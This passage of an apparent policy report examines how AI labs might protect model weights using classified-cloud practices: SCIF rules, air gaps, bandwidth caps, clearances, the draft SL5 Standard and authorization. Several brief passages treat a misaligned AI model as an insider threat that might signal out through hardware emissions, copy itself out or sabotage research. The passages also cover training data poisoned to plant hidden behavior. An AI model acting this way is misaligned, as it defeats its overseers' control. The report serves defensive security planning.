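- no windows, except where safety codes require them
- pairs of interlocking doors at every entrance, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else
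- alarms on every way in and motion sensors inside

Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved containers, and within 5 if they are not. Weights on a running machine are more like papers on a desk than papers in a safe, so the 5-minute limit is probably right for a lab.

The rules also cover signals that computers give off by accident. Electronic equipment emits faint radio waves, and the power it draws varies with the work it is doing. Someone who measures either one with sensitive instruments can sometimes reconstruct part of the data. The government calls both this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. The defenses include metal shielding in the walls, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. For racks that process weights, Thiergart and colleagues add shielded enclosures that reduce signals by 100 decibels, or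 a factor of ten billion in power. The enclosures are meant to guard against both spies with antennas and an AI model that deliberately varies its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

Stray signals probably carry too little information for anyone to collect a terabyte of weights from them, but they could reveal an encryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. A thief with the key could then read an encrypted copy of the weights stolen some other way.

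Cables between buildings need protection as well. Ordinary SCIF rules require hardened, alarmed conduit only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues would require it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if encrypted.

The drafters doubt that the existing building rules are enough for an AI data center, which has far more power and cooling equipment than an office of intelligence analysts. They think the government directive may need a supplement for AI data centers. They have not yet decided how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between secure areas, or whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. A lab could build to these specifications itself, but it is less clear who could credibly approve the result.

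### Two attacks that got through

In 2008 someone plugged an infected removable drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East. The worm on it spread through the military's networks, including classified ones with no connection to the internet. The Defense Department temporarily banned removable drives, took more than a year to clean up, and later blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Public accounts don't establish whether any secrets got out.

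Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. The worm probably arrived on removable drives, perhaps through contractors who worked at the plant. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

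Both worms got in because the people inside needed files from outside. Classified regions have the same need, and Google's instructions for its air-gapped cloud list a thumb drive as one way to bring in the software. An air gap reduces the routes in to a few that people can watch, so its security depends on how well they watch them.

Getting information out of an air-gapped network is harder than getting malware in. Stuxnet didn't need to send anything out, because it was built to do damage inside. A worm built for spying has to send back what it reads, for example on an infected drive that someone later plugs into an ordinary computer. One careless moment is enough to leak a report of a few pages, but to steal weights the worm would have to move terabytes without anyone noticing. An air gap therefore ought to protect weights from theft better than it protects documents from theft or weights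 from sabotage.

Removable media are a large exception. A terabyte now fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a person who can plug in a card and leave with it could take the weights without using a network. Isolation therefore has to include disabling ports and searching people at the door, and it depends heavily on who is allowed in.

### The SL5 Standard's network rules

Under the SL5 Standard, a lab would develop, train and use its protected models on the SL5 Network, the outer of the two isolated networks. The network can include several data centers and offices, which Thiergart and colleagues propose connecting with encrypted links. Each link would need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product would not expose the traffic.

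A lab may have several Weight Enclaves, but each must be in a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, and nobody may develop code there interactively. Experiments that the models design and run take place outside, in confined parts of the wider network.

Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but staff and programs elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send an enclave requests and get answers back. As with the government's cross-domain devices, this is a controlled connection and not an air gap in the official sense. It is safer than an ordinary connection because hardware limits how much data can leave per second. The limit would hold even if an attacker secretly controlled the software on both sides. Data too large to send within the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

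The draft also covers incoming data, which waits in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for hostile content, such as training examples meant to plant hidden behavior in a model. Suspicious items go into quarantine, and people review at least a sample of them. The drafters concede that the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker. In that respect a lab is worse off than the military was in 2008, because it needs outside data to train models and can't ban it for a few months.

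### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large and most useful answers are small. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying them out over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

Even a 10-megabit connection can carry about 200,000 words a second (at six characters a word, including the space). That is far more than a lab's staff could read.

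Whether 9.3 days is long enough depends on how quickly the lab would notice the theft. If its security team reliably notices unusual traffic within a day, the thief gets about a tenth of the file. But the limit is supposed to protect the weights even if nobody notices, and then the copy has to take longer than the weights stay worth stealing. To stretch the copy to six months, the lab would have to set the limit at about half a megabit per second. That is still enough for some 10,000 words a second, but it could be tight for a lab with thousands of AI agents running experiments and returning code, logs and images. Thieves can also shorten the copy by rounding the weights to fewer digits, which makes the file smaller but the model somewhat worse.

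Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of threshold as an open question. They suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only summaries of results. They say the whole approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross. If that stopped being true, the lab would need some other control.

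### Which lab work fits behind the gap

Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. This claim presumably covers the classified regions. How much use a lab would give up for that defense depends greatly on the kind of work.

Training in one building suits an air gap best. Data flows mostly inward, and the weights don't have to leave during training. The main drawbacks are inconveniences. Engineers who are used to changing code and rerunning it within minutes would have to wait for tests and signatures, and all the chips would have to be in one place. Nevo would start smaller, with government pilot facilities that run finished models but don't do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

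**Internal use** also fits, since researchers' questions and a model's answers need little bandwidth. But any system with network access to the protected models has to be inside a secure area, so the researchers would have to work in one too. Thiergart and colleagues mention offices in San Francisco as an example. People there would work without phones, wireless headsets or video calls, and the lab would have to bring in copies of whatever they normally look up online. Intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades, but their employees knew about the restrictions when they applied.

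Training a model across several sites is difficult under a tight bandwidth limit. In the standard method, groups of chips each work on part of the data and then combine their updates to the model, and a full set of updates is normally about as large as the weights. At 10 megabits per second, each exchange of a one-terabyte model's updates would take more than nine days. The lab could raise the limit, but a connection fast enough for the updates would also be fast enough to copy the weights out.

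Some training methods need far fewer exchanges between sites. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, discusses DiLoCo, in which each site trains by itself for, say, 100 steps before the sites compare results. Couriers could then carry the exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest swapping updates on physical media once a day during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but call the idea speculative. A courier who delivers a one-terabyte drive every day moves as much data as a connection of about 93 megabits per second. However, the lab's most valuable data would be on the road every day, protected only by encryption and the couriers.

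The drafters chose couriers because they are not sure anyone can secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a hostile state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence either way. If no one can secure such a link, they expect the rule to severely limit or rule out training across sites.

Classified clouds routinely depend on long-distance links, and the agencies evidently consider the risk acceptable. But they can use Type 1 encryption devices, which the NSA certifies for the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues rate these above the commercial devices they specify, and say a lab might prefer them if the government cooperates. Without that help, a lab can copy the layout of a classified cloud but not all of the equipment that makes the layout safe.

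**Serving the public** is incompatible with an air gap, because customers on the internet can't reach a network that has no connection to it. A limit on outgoing data would also protect the weights much less, because it would have to allow all the customer traffic. A service that sent its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four and a half characters each, would produce 4.5 terabytes of text, more than four times the size of the example weights. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would have them all in about 22 days.

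Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them. Limiting bandwidth doesn't prevent this, since the lab is selling the outputs.

A lab could keep its strongest model on the isolated network and sell weaker ones from ordinary regions. That would suit the kind of lab the drafters have in mind, which uses its best model to do research. A lab that depends on selling its best model would have to keep those weights on machines with some path to the internet. It could still limit outgoing traffic, control which code runs and shield the building, but it would lack the air gap that every classified region has had since 2014.

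## Cleared staff: who may touch the machines

An air gap keeps outsiders off the network but doesn't protect against the people inside. Someone has to replace failed disks, install updates and restart machines, and in a classified region those people usually work for the provider. Agencies accept this because the government has investigated each of these workers and can withdraw its approval at any time, but a lab can't order a government investigation of anyone.

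### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. They first need a job that requires access to classified information and a government agency willing to sponsor them. Companies may request clearances only for their own employees and consultants, and only for as many as the work needs. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees."

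The person then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally called the SF-86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, using automated searches where they can, and interview people about anything that looks troubling. Confidential and Secret clearances need a moderate investigation, while Top Secret and SCI need a deeper one. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

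Officials decide whether someone is eligible for a clearance by weighing the findings of a background investigation against 13 published guidelines, on subjects such as foreign influence, financial problems and past mishandling of protected information. For most company employees, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people and companies for the Pentagon, makes the decision. If the agency later suspends or revokes someone's eligibility, the employer must cut off their access immediately.

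Even with a clearance, a person may see only information that they have a validated need to know, according to a RAND guide to the clearance process. Company employees must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every several years. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended those reinvestigations for company staff. Automated systems now check records continuously, and everyone submits a fresh questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Continuous checks can turn up an arrest or a sudden debt within days, which the old system might have missed for years. They are less likely to turn up a change of loyalty, which often leaves no public record.

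### Why a company cannot clear its own people

A company needs its own approval, usually called a facility clearance, before any of its employees can see classified information. This falls under the National Industrial Security Program, which also covers Amazon's new service for defense contractors. Despite the name, a facility clearance is a judgment about the company, which needs separate approval for any building where it stores classified information.

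Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company must meet these conditions, among others:

- It needs access to classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government.
- It is organized under American law and located in the United States or its territories.
- It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct.
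- Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program all hold clearances.
- It is not under so much foreign influence that access would be against the national interest.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a clearance, since the company can't apply for itself. DCSA then checks that the company needs classified information to perform a classified contract. According to Cooley GO, a law firm's website for start-ups, a form called the DD 254 normally establishes this need. It accompanies the contract and specifies the clearance level the work requires.

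These rules make it hard for a lab to get staff cleared just to protect its own weights. The weights ordinarily aren't classified, so working on them doesn't require access to classified information, and no agency has grounds to sponsor the lab. The government designed the system to control access to its own secrets, not to screen staff for private companies.

A lab with a classified contract is in a better position because the government would clear the employees who worked on it, and the lab could presumably make the same people responsible for its commercial weights. But the lab couldn't request extra clearances for that purpose. The government may also end the facility clearance once the company no longer needs it, so the lab's security would depend on winning further classified contracts.

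The regulations also mention a separate critical infrastructure program that the Department of Homeland Security oversees. It might help a lab's executives hear classified warnings about threats, but it is not a way to vet everyone who handles a server.

### Foreign ownership

Foreign ownership could stop some labs from getting a facility clearance even with a sponsor. Officials consider whether foreign interests could control or influence the company's management or operations. Among other things, they look at any stake held by a foreign government and at that government's security agreements with the United States. If they find the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, it is ineligible under the Code of Federal Regulations until it puts protective measures in place.

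The measures depend on how much control the foreign investor has. A company with a small foreign shareholder might need only a board resolution that keeps the shareholder away from classified work. A company with a foreign parent may need a special security agreement, under which cleared Americans on the board oversee the classified work, or a proxy agreement, under which cleared Americans exercise the parent's voting rights.

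A state-backed fund from Qatar has invested in Anthropic, and one from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI. Minority stakes like these are probably manageable, since large defense contractors also have foreign shareholders. A lab with a foreign parent would have more trouble, particularly at Top Secret.

A lab could adopt these arrangements without any clearance. For example, its board could bar investors' representatives from security decisions and from learning where the weights are. No official would check that the lab complied, but the measure would cost little.

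### Who may work on a Secret cloud

The citizenship rules that Microsoft lists for IL6 apply to provider staff with access to the data. Contractors also need at least a Secret clearance to use SIPRNet, the network that IL6 regions connect to. This requirement appears in a checklist for the department's security inspectors, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2024). Inspectors use the government's clearance database to confirm that contractors' employees hold the clearances their contract requires.

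Below Secret, the department accepts permanent residents as well as citizens for handling sensitive data, and they don't all need clearances.

At every level, the rules cover people who can reach the data. Programmers in many countries, most without clearance, write the provider's ordinary cloud software, and much of their code ends up in the classified copy. The agencies manage this by testing the software and controlling what comes in, since it would be impractical for Amazon or Microsoft to rebuild its whole cloud with cleared programmers.

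### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Defense Department systems. The department's citizenship rules had made officials worry about Microsoft's foreign employees, and the company developed the arrangement to satisfy them.

The arrangement relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. When a system had a problem, an engineer abroad worked out which commands would fix it, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud. Only the escort was logged in, so Microsoft could say that the engineers had no direct access.

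But the escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to police the engineers' work, according to ProPublica. Even a loyal escort can't tell a repair from a back door if they can't read the script. A clearance investigation looks for signs that a person might betray the country, but it doesn't test whether they understand the commands they type.

The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which ProPublica describes as including material that directly supports military operations. Both levels are below Secret, and Fox News also reported that the escorted work was below the classified level. None of the reporting places escorts in a classified region. An engineer in China couldn't join a live session there, because the region has no outside connection. The method could still work, though more slowly, if a cleared operator asked a colleague outside for advice and typed in whatever command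 came back.

The government overlooked the practice through three administrations. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica that he "probably should have known about this". Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan it had submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers. Officials assessing the cloud from that plan would have had no reason to ask who was writing the commands.

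Changes followed quickly:

- In July, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems. ProPublica asked whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, and whether escorts would continue, but the company declined to answer.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and he ordered a review.
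- In August, the department announced an audit. According to ProPublica, it also left open the possibility that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk.
- In September, it barred vendors from using personnel based in China, as Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports. Vendors must also keep records of the maintenance that their foreign engineers do.

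Congress put a similar ban, covering China and other adversary countries, into the defense policy act it passed that December. The rules are narrower than Hegseth's post. They exclude engineers in adversary countries, but an engineer in a friendly country can apparently still direct an escort, as long as the vendor keeps a record. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a service for unclassified government work.

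The citizenship rule failed because it governed only who could handle the data, so Microsoft could argue that it complied as long as a cleared American entered the commands. A contract that limited "access to the weights" to vetted staff would leave the same loophole. The lab would also need to know who writes the commands and whether the person running them can judge what they do. Requiring tested and signed code, as the SL5 Standard does inside the Weight Enclave, would solve most of the problem, because an escort couldn't run a newly pasted script there.

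### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances with access to SCI and had jobs keeping computer systems running. Neither worked for a cloud provider, but their jobs were much closer to those of a provider's operators than an intelligence analyst's would be.

Snowden worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the NSA, where in 2012 and 2013 he copied many documents about surveillance and gave some of them to journalists. A congressional committee put the number he copied at 1.5 million, which he disputes. He had passed the CIA's vetting and a reinvestigation in 2011. A government review later found the reinvestigation inadequate, partly because investigators had not properly verified his account of an earlier security violation.

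A better background investigation might have stopped Snowden, but that is far from certain, because he seems to have had no foreign handler or large debts to find. The NSA's access rules failed more clearly, because they let one administrator access an enormous range of files, collect them with automated tools and carry them out of the building without a colleague's approval.

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, responded to Edward Snowden's leaks by requiring two people for certain system administration tasks. He also planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent by automating their work. Moving to a cloud fits that plan, since the cloud's control plane does much of what administrators once did by hand. But each remaining administrator can then do more damage.

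Teixeira was a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared secret reports, many about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group, and the leak became public in April 2023. He had received his clearance despite a visible warning. Local police had refused him a gun permit because of remarks he made at school about weapons and violence.

An Air Force investigation found that supervisors knew he had been reading intelligence unrelated to his job, and that some had told him to stop. Several didn't report it to security officials, who could probably have ended the leak months earlier. The unit's night shift worked for hours without supervision, and nobody tracked what people printed.

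His job was to maintain the network, so he had no need to know what most of the reports said. The system still gave him access to them, and the only barrier was a rule he was supposed to follow voluntarily. The need-to-know rule protects information much better when software enforces it.

Vetting reduces the number of disloyal people in a building but can't eliminate them, and it is worst at predicting how someone's beliefs will change. Access limits protect against the people vetting misses. A lab should spend on access limits first because it can build them without the government's help. It can disable ports, encrypt files, require a second person and keep administrators out of anything they don't need.

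### The SL5 Standard's private version

Thiergart and colleagues propose what they call the strongest feasible private approximation of the clearance system. Under their draft SL5 Standard, a lab would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, and review the assignments every year.

| | Government clearance | SL5 Standard |
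|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The lab |
| Disclosure form | SF-86 or its successor | A "Private SF-86" at all five levels |
| Sources | Include government records closed to private employers | Those a private company may lawfully use |
| Interviews | Where the investigation requires them | The person and their references, at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
| Renewal | New form every five years, with continuous checks | From every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5, with monitoring |

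At SenL-1, the lab would repeat its checks about 3.3 times as often as the government collects a new form, and at SenL-5 about 4.6 times as often. But the added frequency helps less than these ratios suggest, because the lab would search fewer records. A private investigator can find a criminal conviction or an unpaid debt, but only a government is likely to know that the applicant's old friend is an intelligence officer. Someone who lies on the private form also generally risks being fired, while lying on the government's form is a crime.

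Obligations would increase with each level. Staff at SenL-3 would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 would also give notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the lab. The lab would monitor custodians intensively while they used the most sensitive systems.

Two rules would guard against disloyalty among vetted staff. Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Ideally the system would enforce this cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person could use it alone. The lab would also require at least two authorized people to be present in its secure areas at all times.

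A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a second person helps so much. Suppose a lab has 200 custodians, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance of at least one spy among them is about 18 percent. The chance of two or more is about 1.7 percent, and the two would still have to arrange to work together. The calculation treats each recruitment as independent, but a capable intelligence service with one spy in place would look for a second, and the spy could tell it whom to approach. For that reason the government's general security catalog, on which Thiergart and colleagues build, suggests rotating the pairs.

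Only people at SenL-5 could enter the secure areas without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside vendors, would need a SenL-5 employee beside them the whole time, and the lab would log everything they did. A provider's technician who came to replace a failed server would presumably count as a vendor. Escorting would fail here in the same way if the escort didn't understand the repair, so the lab would need escorts who know hardware well enough to notice when a technician installs something extra.

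The escort rule also creates a staffing problem, because researchers who use the protected models would have to work inside secure areas. If there are hundreds of researchers, either they all need the clearance level meant for a few custodians, or the custodians spend their days escorting them. The drafters will probably have to loosen the rule for offices, where researchers can use a model but can't reach its weights.

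The staff rules don't cover the AI models themselves, and no background check exists for a model. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider threat, and they expect later versions of the draft to address it more directly. Many of the measures against human insiders would also help here, since a hardware limit or a missing half of a key would stop a model just as it would stop an employee.

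Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be sufficient against the most capable nation-states. If it cannot, they think the government could help through classified contracts, by sharing information with the lab, or through a new law. They also doubt that some U.S. states would permit all the monitoring they want, and mention privacy laws in California and Illinois.

### Citizenship and hiring law

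Federal hiring law would restrict a lab that wanted to copy IL6's citizenship rule. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers with more than three employees may not reject a protected person because of citizenship status. Protected people include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Workers on temporary visas, such as the H-1B visa common in the technology industry, aren't protected.

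The law has an exception for cases where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. The provider of a Secret cloud can rely on that exception because the Defense Department imposes the rule. A frontier lab protecting its own weights can't, because the SL5 Standard is a private document and adopting it would not create a legal requirement. The lab could therefore decline to hire visa holders as custodians without violating this particular law, but it couldn't require citizenship.

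In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. The department said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export-control laws allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. It dropped the case in 2025, but the law it sued under didn't change.

Civil rights law prohibits most employers from rejecting someone because of national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order. A clearance investigator may ask at length about an applicant's relatives in China and weigh the risk that someone will threaten them. A lab can ask about foreign contacts too, but if it then mostly rejects applicants born in China, it may have to defend its reasons in court. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how a lab should screen non-citizens and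 staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

### How much of the workforce is foreign

These restrictions would affect a large share of AI researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent in 2019.

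The count is several years old, and where someone earned a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, because many of these people have since become permanent residents or citizens. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 of the Chinese researchers whom the 2019 count had placed at American institutions and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Labs generally don't publish their employees' citizenship, so outsiders can't tell how many would qualify for a clearance.

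A lab that applied a citizens-only rule to all its staff would lose many of its best researchers, some of whom might go to work for a rival. The classified clouds avoid a loss on this scale by restricting only the people who operate them. A lab could similarly limit custody of the weights to a few dozen people, while most researchers worked through interfaces that never showed them the weights. The fewer people who need the strictest vetting, the fewer legal and hiring problems the lab would face.

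Nuclear power offers a model between private vetting and a security clearance. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require companies that run commercial reactors to investigate anyone who will have unescorted access to the sensitive parts of a plant. The checks include a psychological assessment and a search of FBI criminal records. Most of the people checked never see a classified document. Nevo cites the commission as a precedent in his proposal for screening AI staff. He wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for cyber defense, to design the process with DCSA, and thinks the screening may need exemptions from employment law.

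This would suit a lab better than asking for clearances, because it would give the lab access to better records and legal cover for stricter hiring rules without classifying the weights. But Congress or a regulator would have to create it and decide which companies and jobs it covers. Nevo also suggests speeding up clearances for key people in the industry. Those people could then learn from the government which foreign services are trying to recruit their colleagues, which even a careful private investigator is unlikely to discover.

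## Authorization: who decides that a cloud is safe enough

Just as the government clears people before they handle secrets, an official must approve a computer system before an agency puts secrets on it. The official judges the whole system, including its buildings, staff, software and connections to other networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all needed this approval for their classified clouds. A lab with enough money could copy many of the technical conditions, but the approval is harder to copy because its value depends on who gives it.

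### What the official signs

An authorization to operate, or ATO, is a named senior official's signed decision to let a system run and to accept the risk that remains after the security work. Under federal policy, the official accepts that risk on behalf of the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. Because the official signs the decision, inspectors general and congressional committees know whom to question if the system fails.

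An authorizing official decides whether an agency needs a cloud system enough to justify the remaining risk. The official may use the work of a certifier, who compares a product with a written standard, and an auditor, who checks whether an organization does what it promised or what a rule requires. The certifier doesn't decide how the customer uses the product, and the auditor doesn't decide what to do about any shortfall. People often call an authorized cloud "certified". The intelligence agencies used to call the testing "certification" and the decision "accreditation", and both words still turn up in discussions of classified clouds.

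An authorization also does not guarantee security. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of senior State and Commerce Department officials on a Microsoft service that had a federal authorization. The networks from which Snowden and Teixeira took documents presumably had authorizations too. The official who signs an authorization accepts some risk of failure.

### The steps before and after the signature

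The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's general security guidance, sets out the process that federal agencies follow.

The agency first categorizes the system by rating the harm that would follow if secrets leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered the data (integrity) and if the system stopped working (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high. Civilian agencies then apply the highest of the three to the whole system. For national security systems, which include all classified systems, the ratings stay separate, giving 27 possible combinations.

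A cloud can have a Secret label without a high rating. Microsoft says that IL6 covers information up to moderate confidentiality and integrity. Its own Secret cloud is rated high on both, and it claims that no other classified cloud is. Two providers can therefore both advertise IL6 after meeting different requirements.

Next, the agency chooses security measures, called controls, from NIST's catalog SP 800-53. The catalog has more than 1,000 controls in 20 families, covering subjects from door locks to encryption. Many have a blank for the agency to fill in, such as how often to rescreen staff. Agencies start from a ready-made selection called a baseline and add controls for special needs, often from a published set called an overlay. The SL5 Standard is one such overlay.

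Assessors then examine the documents, interview staff and test the machines. For systems with moderate or high ratings, they must be independent of the people who built and run the system. The assessors report whether each control works, and the system's owner lists the weaknesses still to fix, with a deadline for each.

The authorizing official reads the security plan, the assessors' report and the list of weaknesses, and then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses. NIST reserves this role for government personnel because the official exercises government authority, so a contractor can prepare all the evidence but can't sign the authorization.

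Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. An authorization traditionally lasted no more than three years, which suits a system that rarely changes. A cloud provider changes its software constantly, so the system soon differs from the one officials authorized, and they need regular reports of new flaws, new services and incidents.

### How the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon apply them

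Intelligence Community Directive 503, which took effect in 2008, brought the intelligence agencies into this process. The head of each agency is responsible for its authorization decisions and can appoint officials to make them. The directive encourages agencies to accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Its stated aim is to protect both an agency's information and the agency's ability to do its job, so an official can accept a less secure system if analysts badly need it.

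Microsoft said its Top Secret authorization under this directive covers the "infrastructure". If an agency builds an intelligence database on that infrastructure, the database is a new system, and the agency's own official still has to decide whether to run it.

The Defense Department makes the same division more explicit. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses a provider against the department's cloud security guide and, if satisfied, issues a provisional authorization. For IL6, the assessors begin with the roughly 410 controls in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for unclassified cloud services. They add the Defense Department's own controls and an overlay for classified information, and check that the provider meets the rules on separation and citizenship.

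The authorization is provisional because DISA makes it before knowing what any particular customer will do with the cloud. It saves each agency from assessing the provider from scratch. The agency then has to authorize the part it controls:

| Part of the system | What the provider's authorization covers | What the agency must still authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Guards, doors and alarms at the data centers | Its own offices and terminals |
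| Machines | Servers, storage and the hypervisor | The operating systems on virtual machines it rents |
| People | The provider's administrators | Its own users and what each may open |
| Software | Services that DISA has assessed | Its own applications, and those it buys from other companies |

The list of assessed services changes over time. When Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud in 2021, it had 73 services in its Secret cloud and was still adding more. An agency that wants a service DISA has not assessed usually has to wait or persuade its own official to accept the risk.

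A lab that rented an isolated region would take on most of the agency's responsibilities. Even with an excellent provider, the lab could lose its weights by giving an account to the wrong person.

An AI lab cannot get an IL6 authorization just by building to the same specification. Under Defense Department rules, only a provider with a contract from the department or another federal agency may offer an IL6 service. A provider that already has IL6 could build the lab a similar region, but the government's authorization would not cover it.

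### When the official accepts less

An official who learns that a security control has failed can still authorize the cloud. The official can set a deadline for the repair, ask for another protection in the meantime, keep the most sensitive data out, or accept the weakness. Authorization does not itself make the cloud safer, so a sound decision depends on the official understanding the weakness.

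The CIA's unwitting change to Amazon's promise about malicious code shows how that understanding can fail. Because contracting and authorization are separate jobs, an authorizing official who relied on the original promise might not have heard that it had changed. Assessors could have tested the software for malicious code, but testing would not have shown that Amazon no longer had to report such code immediately.

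Microsoft's digital escorts were a worse case because the company's security plan left out the foreign engineers, and officials accepted a risk they did not know about.

If DISA grants a provisional authorization despite a weakness, such as a flaw in how the provider installs updates, every agency that relies on the authorization also takes on that weakness. Each agency may assume that another looked at it closely. Even if ten agencies use the same classified cloud, most of them may have relied on a single assessment, so advocates of the analogy shouldn't treat the number of agencies as the number of independent checks.

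An official can withdraw an authorization, but that would disrupt every agency system running on the cloud.

### What an outsider can check

Most of the rules are public, including SP 800-53, Directive 503 and the Defense Department's cloud guide. Providers are quick to announce the authorizations they receive. Microsoft also publishes a list of the services its IL6 authorization covers, but it refers anyone who wants the authorization letter to DISA.

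The evidence behind the letter includes the security plan, the assessors' findings, the unrepaired weaknesses, and any conditions the official set. This is the evidence a lab would most want to see, but it isn't public. There are good reasons to keep it secret, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. But an outsider can learn only what the assessors had to examine and that an official was satisfied. The public found out about the gap in Microsoft's plan because ProPublica obtained a copy.

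A lab employee with a clearance could see some of these documents if their work on a government contract required it, but choosing a provider for the lab's own weights would not normally be a valid reason. The lab can probably learn more about the provider's ordinary cloud. Providers commonly give SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls, to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

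An official's signature authorizing a cloud is still evidence that the cloud is secure, because an official whose agency would suffer from a leak has reason to examine it carefully before signing. How much a lab can rely on that signature depends on how similar its situation is to the agency's. The official may have accepted a weakness because the agency could limit the damage, for example by keeping its most sensitive compartments elsewhere. A lab that keeps its whole model in one place can't limit the damage that way.

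### Who signs for a lab

A lab's own weights are not a federal system, so no federal official has to authorize the machines that hold them, and the lab's managers decide whether those machines are safe enough. A theft would cost the lab money and its lead over competitors, but much of the harm would fall on other people, such as those a hostile state attacked with the stolen model. Nobody outside the lab has the job of deciding whether to accept that risk.

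The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, deals with one part of this problem, the approval of buildings. When the government approves a SCIF, an accrediting official decides whether the building meets the rules. The standard gives that role to the lab's chief security officer or the site's security manager. But version 0.1 uses only ten of the 20 control families in SP 800-53 and omits the one on assessment, authorization and monitoring, so it doesn't specify who accepts the risk of running the SL5 Network as a whole. The complete version will presumably include that family, but the drafters will then have to find someone to do a job that NIST gives only to government staff.

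#### For self-approval

Agencies also approve their own systems. The CIA official who authorizes a CIA system works for the CIA and wants its analysts to have good tools. Self-approval alone can't disqualify an authorization, or most government authorizations would be worthless.

A lab's security chief may also know the system better than any outside inspector could. Finding and training inspectors would be hard to do within the Task Force's six-month target, and each one would be another person who knows where the weights are and how to reach them. There is also no clear alternative for now, because a lab without classified work has no government sponsor for a SCIF. If a rule required government accreditation, that lab would have no approved building.

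Self-approval makes more sense when a lab rents its machines than when it has spent two years constructing its own building. A security chief who approves a provider's region is judging another company's work, much as DISA does, and can walk away if the provider won't fix a problem.

#### Against it

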